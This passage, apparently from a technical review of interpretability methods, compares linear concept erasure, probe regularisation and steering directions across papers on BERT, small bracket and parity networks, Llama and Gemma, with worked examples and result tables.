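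| Method | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 779 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean Projection | 41 | 14.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 14.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

Guessing the most common relation would be right 11.4% of the time, so all three methods removed nearly everything a linear probe could read. BERT seems to use grammatical relations to predict words, because both newer methods did much more damage than random removal. But the drop was 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

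A two-coordinate example (not from these papers) shows why iterative projection removes so much. Let the concept $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the activations be $h = (y + n,\; n)$, where $n$ is independent noise with standard deviation 0.2. The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives $y$ exactly. Removing that direction leaves both coordinates equal to $y/2 + n$, and a new probe still predicts $y$ correctly 99.4% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases the concept but also erases $n$, which the network might use for another purpose. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so Mean Projection removes that coordinate and leaves $n$ intact.

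A probe's direction is the best one for reading a concept, but it can be quite different from the direction along which the concept changes the activations. A ridge penalty brings the two closer together. As the penalty strength λ grows, the regression weights turn towards the difference between the class averages, so deleting the probe's direction once removes more of the concept.

*LEACE* (2023) also gives a formula for the case in which the experimenter knows the concept's value $z$ for every input:

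$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\,(z - \bar z).$$

Here $\Sigma_{hz}$ holds the covariances between the activations and the concept, $\Sigma_{zz}$ is the covariance matrix of the concept, and $\bar z$ is its mean. The formula subtracts what a regression of $h$ on $z$ predicts. Reverse R² comes from the same regression, so it is the share of the activations' variance that this erasure removes. A concept with a linear probe R² of 1 and a reverse R² of 0.02 can be erased by removing only 2% of the variance.

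### Deleting only one direction

Many researchers delete only the single direction a probe found, without repeating the process, and then rerun the network. They treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needed the concept, and a small drop as evidence that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether such a deletion removes the concept by fitting a new probe to the altered activations.

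Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks, with four random seeds each. The tasks were to output the bracket depth at every position, to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd (parity), and to keep track of a sequence of permutations. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, probe accuracy for depth was 1.000 before the deletion and 1.000 for a new probe afterwards. For parity in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. For concepts with several classes, accuracy recovered with a new probe even when Jiang deleted all the directions that the original probe used.

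In Jiang's minimal example of the problem, the activations hold two copies of a concept, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first copy, even though the concept is still there, and stays the same if it uses the second, even though it depends on the concept. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network needed the concept.

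Exact copies probably aren't the reason in Jiang's networks. The probes had a ridge penalty, which would split the weight evenly between two identical coordinates, and deleting the resulting direction removes both copies at once. The shared-noise example is likely closer to what happened.

Deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the small parity and permutation networks' task accuracy above chance, which would normally suggest that they didn't need the concept. In the bracket transformer, it removed close to a third, although a new probe could still read depth perfectly. An appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so the contrast may be less sharp.

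Rescaling can also make a deletion ineffective. Jiang scaled every activation to the same variance before fitting the probes, then converted the directions back to the original scale, which puts large weights on activations that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, activations varied no more along the resulting parity direction than along a random one, and deleting it changed the accuracy by 0.02%. Because this small change reflects the choice of direction, it doesn't show whether the model needs parity.

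The same thing happens in much larger models. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tried to remove information about which language a maths problem is written in from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They removed up to ten directions based on the average activations for eleven languages. In three of the models, the old probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% at the layers they singled out. A newly trained probe stayed above 99.7% at every layer they tested. One likely reason is that they found the directions on one set of problems and removed them on another, where the averages would be slightly different.

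### Full erasure

Jiang then replaced the single deletion with iterative projection, up to a limit of 100 directions in the small networks and 256 in the pretrained ones. The pretrained models were Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Jiang fine-tuned them on the same tasks. The loss below is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that disappears:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

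| Task | Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Small transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
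| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Chance is 0.50 for parity and 0.09 for depth. On parity, the two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their accuracy above chance when the probe's directions were removed, and less than 0.03 when random directions were removed. The two larger losses are averages over four seeds that varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. For depth, removing fewer directions gives a clearer comparison, because 100 is most of the small transformer's 128. It lost 0.83 of its accuracy above chance when 32 of the probe's directions were removed, and 0.04 when 32 random ones were.

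Most of these erasures are incomplete, since the probe reached chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs before Jiang ran out of directions to remove. Jiang therefore treats the pretrained losses as lower bounds on the losses from complete erasure. That is reasonable if removing more directions never helps the network, although iterative projection may also be removing information other than parity.

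These networks have to output parity, so they would be expected to need it. In most of the small parity networks, Jiang erased it from the last layer, just before the output. The experiment is therefore most useful as a test of the methods on a question with a known answer. Full erasure mostly gave the correct result, that the networks need parity, while deleting one direction mostly did not.

One run seems to contradict this. In one of the small Mamba networks, removing 23 directions was enough to lower a new parity probe's accuracy to 0.514, but the network lost no accuracy. Jiang concludes that the network solves the task without linearly decodable parity in that layer. But this is the last layer, so presumably only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow it. If the output layer still gets parity right, parity must be linearly decodable from that layer's input. The ridge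 penalty may have kept the new probe from detecting a faint remaining trace of parity, or the normalisation may have made a nonlinear encoding of parity linear. Fitting a probe without a penalty after the normalisation would help decide between these explanations.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

Researchers often intervene at the layer with the best probe score. Jiang probed three pretrained models for bracket depth and compared the best-scoring layer with the layer where deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy the most. Layers are numbered from 0, and accuracy losses are given as percentages of the accuracy above chance.

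| Model | Layer with the best probe | Probe accuracy | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

In all three models, the layer where deletion did the most damage came before the layer where the probe was most accurate. Mamba gives the clearest evidence of this, because the loss from deletion fell from 46.3 to 0.7 over the last four layers while probe accuracy continued to rise. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy is close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards, so its peak at layer 11 doesn't mean much. On parity, the most damaging and most readable layers in Pythia-160M are the same. Each deletion also removed only one direction, so it measures how much losing that direction harms the network but doesn't show whether the network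 needs the concept.

Elazar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in BERT using repeated erasure, which is better evidence. Erasing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions of hidden words most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions for image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for image regions containing objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count.

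### A network that has to match brackets

In Jiang's bracket task and in the weight-decay experiment, the network has to output the depth. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, gave a transformer a task for which depth is mostly irrelevant. The network predicts the next bracket in strings that contain 20 types of bracket. To close a pair correctly, it must know the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, which they call the top of the stack. The number of other open brackets doesn't affect that choice.

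Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no weight decay. The networks closed at least 98% of pairs correctly even when the two brackets were at least 10 positions apart. They then probed the last layer for the top of the stack, the depth, and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. They describe all three as decodable, but the scores differ widely. The probe for the top of the stack was 100% accurate. The R² for depth was 0.44 in the main network and 0.71 to 0.89 in networks trained on harder versions of the task. For distance, the predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true values but an R² of −0.17.

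The interventions also gave very different results. Removing the depth direction had almost no effect on accuracy for distant pairs. The table shows the losses from removing distance directions in the main network, and from blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner in the harder versions:

| Intervention | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
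| Removing 2 distance directions | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| Removing 8 distance directions | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Removing 32 distance directions | 0.458 | 0.751 |
| Blocking one attention link | 0.967 | 0.014 |

The network finds each bracket's partner by attending to it, and nearly always fails without that attention link. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, then copying in activations from a run with the right one. This always repaired the prediction at the closing bracket when they copied the activations after the second layer's attention, and never when they copied them before it.

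The evidence that the network doesn't use depth and distance is weaker. Sharma and colleagues don't report fitting a new probe after the removal, so depth may still have been readable. They also removed the direction for the top of the stack from the activations, which did far less damage than blocking the attention link. The output layer can't choose the right closing bracket without information about the top of the stack, so the removal must have left much of it in place. Since removing a direction can have little effect even for a concept the network needs, the lack of effect for depth is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

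Removing the directions at the end of the network may also be too late to show whether the network uses them. In another test, Sharma and colleagues removed eight of the probe's directions from the vectors that the second attention layer compares. Attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78, from close to 1. They conclude that these directions help the network find the bracket. They report no comparison with removing random directions, which did a lot of damage elsewhere in the same network. Still, it seems safer to say that the output layer doesn't need the distance directions than that the network doesn't use them.

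An experiment in Jiang's appendix shows more directly how much the required output matters. Jiang trained transformers on the same bracket strings, with the same regularisation, to output either the type of the last open bracket or the depth. In the third of four layers, a probe for the type was 96% accurate in the networks trained to output type, but 54% accurate in those trained to output depth, close to the 50% expected by chance.

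### What linear erasure leaves behind

Erasing a concept with linear probes removes only the information that linear probes can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear probe still reached 85.0%.

In the worst case, erasure doesn't change the activations at all. In the earlier example with $h = (a, b)$ and the concept $ab$, neither coordinate covaries with the product, so LEACE has nothing to remove. The next layer can still compute the product, so a network that relies on it would lose no accuracy. Someone who checked the erasure only with a linear probe would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the concept.

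This makes it difficult to compare networks trained with different weight decay. If stronger weight decay bends a concept into a curve, a linear erasure removes less of it, and the network may lose less accuracy only because more of the concept remains. Suppose, as before, that 13 bracket depths lie in order along three quarters of a circle. Erasing depth as a number removes one of the two coordinates and brings R² to 0. The other coordinate is the same for depths 5 and 7, for 4 and 8, and so on, and only depth 6 has a value to itself. A linear classifier can therefore still get 7 of the 13 depths right, or 54%, compared with 8% for guessing. Erasing the 13 depths as separate classes would remove both coordinates. For a network like Xu's, the experimenter should erase the classes and then also look for depth with a nonlinear probe.

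Later layers can also restore an erased concept. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, or later layers may have recomputed it from the other words. A small loss in performance after erasure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't depend on the concept.

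Nonlinear erasure would address this, but it is much harder. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) prevented one type of nonlinear classifier from recovering gender, but other types still could. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, propose a method meant to work against nonlinear classifiers in general, and measure how much useful information is lost along with the concept. Less is lost when the original model separates its concepts better. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees that the erasure is complete. Its own guarantee requires a representation that is independent of the concept but can reconstruct the original activations when combined with the concept. Stronger methods also make it harder to test whether a network relies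 on a concept, because the more they change the activations, the harder it is to attribute a loss of accuracy to the concept alone.

Another option is to change the concept's value instead of erasing it, as in the Othello experiments that turned one player's disc into the other's. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches in BERT, using sentences in which a verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. They checked with separate probes whether each method completely changed the subject's grammatical number and whether it left a nearby noun's number alone. No method did both well in every layer, but changing the value was more reliable than erasing it in every layer.

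## Belief states and birth years: regularising the probe instead of the network

Researchers often use a probe's weights as the direction along which to change a concept's value inside a network. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that this can fail completely when the probe has no ridge penalty. The unpenalised probe fitted the concept best, but edits along its direction barely changed the network's output. A suitable penalty worsened the fit but made the edits work much better. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came only from regularising the probe.

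### Two networks with known right answers

Judging an edit requires knowing what the network should output afterwards, which is easy in the first testbed. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov process, a random machine whose internal state an observer can't see. The machine has three states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step it stays in its state with probability 90% or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the new state's token with probability 85%, or each of the other two with probability 7.5%.

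An observer can only work out how probable each state is. Let the row vector $b$ hold these three probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $x$. Seeing $x$ changes the belief to

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Starting from equal probabilities, an A raises the probability of the first state to 85%, and a second A raises it to 97%. If a B follows the first A instead, the three probabilities are 36%, 59% and 5%. The best prediction of the next token depends only on the belief, so the correct output for any belief follows by calculation.

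Shai and colleagues used unpenalised linear regression to recover these beliefs from the 64 activations of the final layer. They didn't intervene on the directions they found to test whether the network uses them. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the same network on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens, weighting each sequence by its probability.

The second testbed is Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, and the concept is a person's birth year. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already found directions in Llama 2 that control the birth year it gives. As they moved the activations of the 13-billion-weight version along one of these directions, its answer for the philosopher Karl Popper changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. So if a probe's direction fails to steer Llama-2-7B, the likely cause is the probe,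 not the lack of a usable direction.

Emneby and colleagues gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade. They calculated an expected decade by averaging the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probabilities. The probe predicts the birth year from the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

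An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. Suppose that the base input names someone born in the 1920s and the source input names someone born in the 1980s. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the change to the base's activations is

$$\Delta a = (v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

The base now has the source's value along $v$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the network uses $v$ for the birth year, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's true decade.

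For the belief network, Emneby and colleagues instead made the smallest change to the activations that changes the probe's output to a chosen belief. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for that belief.

Swaps can also be used to find a direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with distributed alignment search, which starts with a random direction, performs many swaps along it, and measures how far the outputs are from what they should be. Gradient descent then turns the direction to reduce that error, while the network's weights stay frozen.

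Their smallest example is a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20°, $h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q$ and $h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$, and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Copying p from the source should change the answer to "true". Copying the unit $h_1$ gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Because p is stored along a direction that combines both units, rotating them back by 20° before the swap isolates it. The sum is then 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

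Geiger and colleagues tried the search on untrained networks with 16 input numbers. It achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, it found directions that controlled the output to some extent. A direction found this way is therefore a good reference point, but it doesn't prove what the network learned in training.

### The weight on each direction

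Emneby and colleagues explain the failure of unpenalised probes by writing the activations in terms of their principal components, whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let $z_{ij}$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along component $i$ and $f_j$ the target, both with their means subtracted. The ridge probe minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_{ij} - f_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i w_i^2.$$

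Multiplying out the square gives products of different coordinates, which add up to zero because the coordinates are uncorrelated. The problem therefore splits into a separate one for each direction. For one direction with coordinate $z_j$ and weight $w$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w\sum_j z_j^2 - \sum_j z_j f_j + \lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

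Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, and $\sigma^2$ is the direction's variance. This version sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so $\lambda/n$ corresponds to the λ of the first section. Without a penalty, the divisor is the variance alone, so a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. The penalty keeps the divisor from falling below $\lambda/n$.

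Suppose that the target has variance 1 and that the network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1.6. A quiet direction that it doesn't use has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Let there also be a loud unused direction, with variance 25,600 and covariance 1.6, which is a correlation of only 0.01 with the target. (The loud direction and the numbers are illustrations, not data from the paper.)

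| λ/n | Weight, used | Weight, quiet | Weight, loud | R² | Angle between probe and used direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.00006 | 0.65 | 88° |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.64 | 1.5° |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.31 | 0.1° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000016 | about 0 | 0.0000016 | 0.00 | 44° |

A small penalty on the probe lowers its R² by 0.01 and turns its direction by 86°. A swap between two inputs along the unpenalised probe's direction would copy about 0.2% of their difference in the coordinate the network uses, while a swap along the penalised probe's direction would copy 99.9%.

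A very large penalty makes the probe's direction worse again. All the divisors become nearly equal, so each weight is nearly proportional to the covariance with the target, and a high-variance direction can have a large covariance with the target even when the correlation is negligible.

### Better steering from a worse fit

Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. The table compares that probe with the unpenalised probe and the direction learned by distributed alignment search. Probe loss is the mean squared error of the reading. For the learned direction, it comes from a regression fitted along that direction. The variance is that of the activations along each direction.

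| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief states | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Belief states | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Belief states | Learned from swaps | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth years | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth years | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
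| Birth years | Learned from swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the belief network, the penalty multiplied the probe loss by 42 and divided the intervention loss by 110. The rescaled birth years have variance 1, so R² is one minus the probe loss. R² is 0.93 without a penalty, 0.75 with it and 0.31 for the learned direction, so the direction that steers best predicts birth year least accurately. An intervention loss of 13.7 is exactly the loss with no edit. It corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades, which the ridge probe reduces to 2.7 and the learned direction to 2.5.

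The most interesting result is that the ridge and learned directions are only 26° apart, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Distributed alignment search should do well on the intervention loss because it minimises that loss. The ridge probes are trained only to predict the birth year, and swaps are used only to choose among a dozen of them.

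The intervention loss is still better evidence than the angle. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular component to a steering vector barely changes its effect. Two directions can therefore be separated by a large angle and still steer almost equally well.

As λ grows, the probe loss only rises, but the intervention loss falls to a minimum and then rises again. In Llama, the ridge direction turns towards the learned one up to that minimum and away from it afterwards. High-variance directions may be the reason. Llama's largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, and the best ridge probe gives it little weight. In the belief network, the angle doesn't grow again after the minimum, so the intervention loss there must rise for some other reason.

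### Noise, or information the network doesn't use?

Even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance. With $n$ independent examples, this is typically $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. The quiet direction in the example would reach its covariance of 0.001 by chance with 100 examples. Dividing by the variance gives a typical unpenalised weight of

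$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma\sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

Much of this fits Llama. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components, the covariance with birth year is within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 are outside that range, but chance alone would put only about 11 there, so some of their covariance with birth year is real.

The one held-out test on Llama supports the same conclusion. Both probes were fitted on 80% of the prompts. The unpenalised probe's loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss was 0.27 and 0.28. So the ridge probe also reads more accurately on new people, and the trade-off between reading and steering in the table exists only on the fitted data. Choosing the penalty by held-out R² would have ruled out the unpenalised probe.

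That result may depend on the number of prompts. Fitting a regression with $d$ inputs to $n$ examples lowers the expected training error to about $1 - d/n$ times the unavoidable error, and multiplies the expected test error by about the inverse of that factor. With 4,096 activations and 6,400 prompts, the factors are 0.36 and 2.8. A training loss of 0.05 then implies an unavoidable error of about 0.14 and a held-out loss of 0.39, which is almost exactly what Emneby and colleagues measured. This estimate isn't in their paper, and it assumes roughly normal activations. With many more prompts, the unpenalised probe's held-out loss should approach 0.14, half that of the ridge probe. If so, the quiet directions hold real information about birth years, and the unpenalised probe would eventually score better on held-out data. An experiment with more prompts could also test whether that probe's direction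 still has no effect.

The belief network is an example of this. Its dataset contains every possible sequence up to eight tokens, so sampling noise can't explain the result. When Emneby and colleagues held out part of the data anyway, the unpenalised probe had a loss of 0.0004 on it, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe, but edits along the unpenalised probe's direction still did nothing. Held-out accuracy can reveal that a probe relies on covariances that don't recur in new data, but not that it relies on recurring ones the network ignores.

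In the belief result, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 92% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. That variance is probably rounding error, because the activations come from a layer normalisation, which subtracts each vector's average and should leave one direction with no variance at all. But the failure doesn't depend on this direction alone. Emneby and colleagues ran distributed alignment search within the seven directions that hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and found none that affected the output. A search within the 100 directions with the most weight in Llama, which hold 35% of the squared weight there, also found none.

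### How far the result goes

Apart from those held-out checks, Emneby and colleagues fitted and tested everything on the same data. They chose λ by the intervention loss that they then report, and chose layer 8 of Llama in a similar way. They had only a dozen values of λ to choose from, so this can't have improved the ridge probe's result much, and it certainly doesn't explain a 110-fold difference. Choosing λ this way is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method, because it requires knowing the correct output after an intervention, and someone who knows that could run distributed alignment search directly.

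The steering is also incomplete, since the best ridge probe leaves half of the squared error on birth years. Some of that error may remain because the model doesn't encode the source's birth year, which no swap can fix. The results come from only two testbeds, and both use regression, whereas most probes are classifiers.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a similar sweep for concepts with two classes, and tested it on held-out data. In three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, they computed the directions

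$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. As with a ridge penalty, a larger λ turns the direction towards the difference between the averages. To compare directions fairly, they chose strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

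They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it. AUROC was highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was near the average variance of an activation within a class. The difference between the averages scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, so a λ chosen to maximise AUROC, even on held-out data, is too small for the best steering.

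How much this matters depends on the concept. When the concept was whether an answer is true, the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between the averages. When it was whether a review is positive, the two directions had about the same effect. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the difference between the averages, but in two of the three models this advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

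### When the penalty hardly changes the score

Other researchers have varied the penalty and concluded that it makes little difference. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, probed a transformer that classifies table rows. When they varied the penalty 10,000-fold, the average accuracy at layer 9 stayed between 77% and 80%, and at every setting it was about 30 points higher than at layer 8. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that varying the penalty over the same range changed the AUROC of a probe for false answers by at most 0.8%, and takes this as evidence that the direction is robust.

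A stable score is enough for Biloš and colleagues, who wanted to know where the classes become readable, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction is stable. In the worked example, R² was 0.65 without a penalty and 0.64 with a small one, although the two probes were almost perpendicular. The score depends on each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the used direction and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the quiet one. The angle between the probes depends only on the weights, which are 0.4 and 10 here. So a quiet direction can dominate the probe's weights but contribute little to its predictions. In *Detection Without Correction*, steering along the probe's direction corrected no answers. A poor direction could explain that, as could the choice of a single layer and token position.

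Comparisons of probe directions confirm that accurate probes can have very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of linear probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer's instructions or the user's when the two conflicted. At their best layers, the probes reached balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 81%, 92% and 97%, but the average cosines between their directions were only 0.02 to 0.30. When used for steering, the most accurate kind, which had almost no penalty, raised compliance with the developer only from 13% to 16%, whereas the average of four logistic probes, each fitted to a different type of conflict, raised it to 53%. At a lower steering strength, compliance was 40% with the average and 11% to 26% with the four probes used separately. Averaging probably cancels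 weights that are peculiar to one probe, which is another way of removing spurious directions.

A probe's direction can also change with the training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares probes trained on five overlapping parts of the same data. The median cosine between the two least similar sets of weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for differences between class averages. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) refits each probe 200 times on resampled data and treats a mean cosine above 0.8 as stable. Refitting can detect sampling noise, but it can't show that the network uses the direction. The belief probe would give the same direction on every refit with the full set of sequences.

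Rescaling the activations can cancel the benefit of the penalty. If all directions have the same variance, the divisors in the formula are all equal, so λ changes only the length of the weight vector. Rescaling every principal component to variance 1 before fitting therefore gives the unpenalised direction for any λ, once the weights are converted back. Rescaling each activation separately, which removes differences in overall scale between networks, has a similar but weaker effect. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) recommends ridge regression for prediction and ordinary regression for steering, the opposite of what Emneby and colleagues do. That may do little harm in a representation whose directions all vary about equally, but it would be a bad choice for Llama.

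A strong penalty doesn't guarantee a good steering direction either. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) made the penalty on logistic probes for false answers 1,000 times stronger, and AUROC rose from 0.935 to 0.957. In a small test on one model, moving the activations along such a probe's weights changed the model's accuracy no more than moving them in random directions did. Moving them along the difference between the class averages changed it by 5.8 points. The usual ways to choose a penalty wouldn't reveal this. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses validation accuracy, and Immer and colleagues use a Bayesian criterion, neither of which involves the network's output.

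### How this compares with weight decay

The ridge penalty and weight decay can both lower a linear probe's score while improving something else. Here the ridge penalty improves steering, and in the bracket network weight decay improved test accuracy. They are also selective in a similar way. The ridge penalty suppresses directions whose variance is small compared with $\lambda/n$. In the calculation for the shape-and-colour network, weight decay removed the components that contributed least to the output.

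Only weight decay changes the network's activations. Refitting the probe with λ = 0 reverses any drop in R² caused by the ridge penalty, so such a drop doesn't show how the network encodes the concept. If weight decay has removed information or made its encoding nonlinear, no setting of the linear probe can recover it. The fall in R² in the bracket experiment could have either cause, depending on how Xu fitted the probe.

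The two penalties could also interact. If stronger weight decay halved the standard deviation of an unused direction and left the used one as it was, the formula for chance covariance implies that the unpenalised probe's weight on the unused direction would double, while that direction's expected contribution to R² would stay at about $1/n$. The probe would become worse for steering without its score changing. Emneby and colleagues didn't vary weight decay, but one could train the bracket transformer at several values of ω and try a range of λ for each. If only the best λ changed with ω, and steering at that λ worked equally well, the network would still encode depth along a usable direction. If steering got worse even at the best λ, a single direction would no longer be enough to control depth.

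## Truth and sentiment in language models: features a probe reads and features that drive the answer

A probe's direction can mix several signals, and a network may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the signals in a probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, 1,600 statements about cities, inventors, translations and similar topics, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

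### Ranking the features twice

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. This one has 16,384 features, and most of them have a weight of zero on any given input. Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ its weight on the current input, and $w$ the direction of the probe. Then

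$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i),$$

so the probe's output is roughly a sum of contributions from the features.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by their effect on the answer, measured as the average size of $\partial M/\partial f_i$ over the statements. The margin $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False" before softmax. A feature ranks high in this second ranking if a small change in its weight changes the margin a lot.

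The two rankings share two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small, but chance would produce only about 0.02 and 2.4 shared features.

### Removing the features

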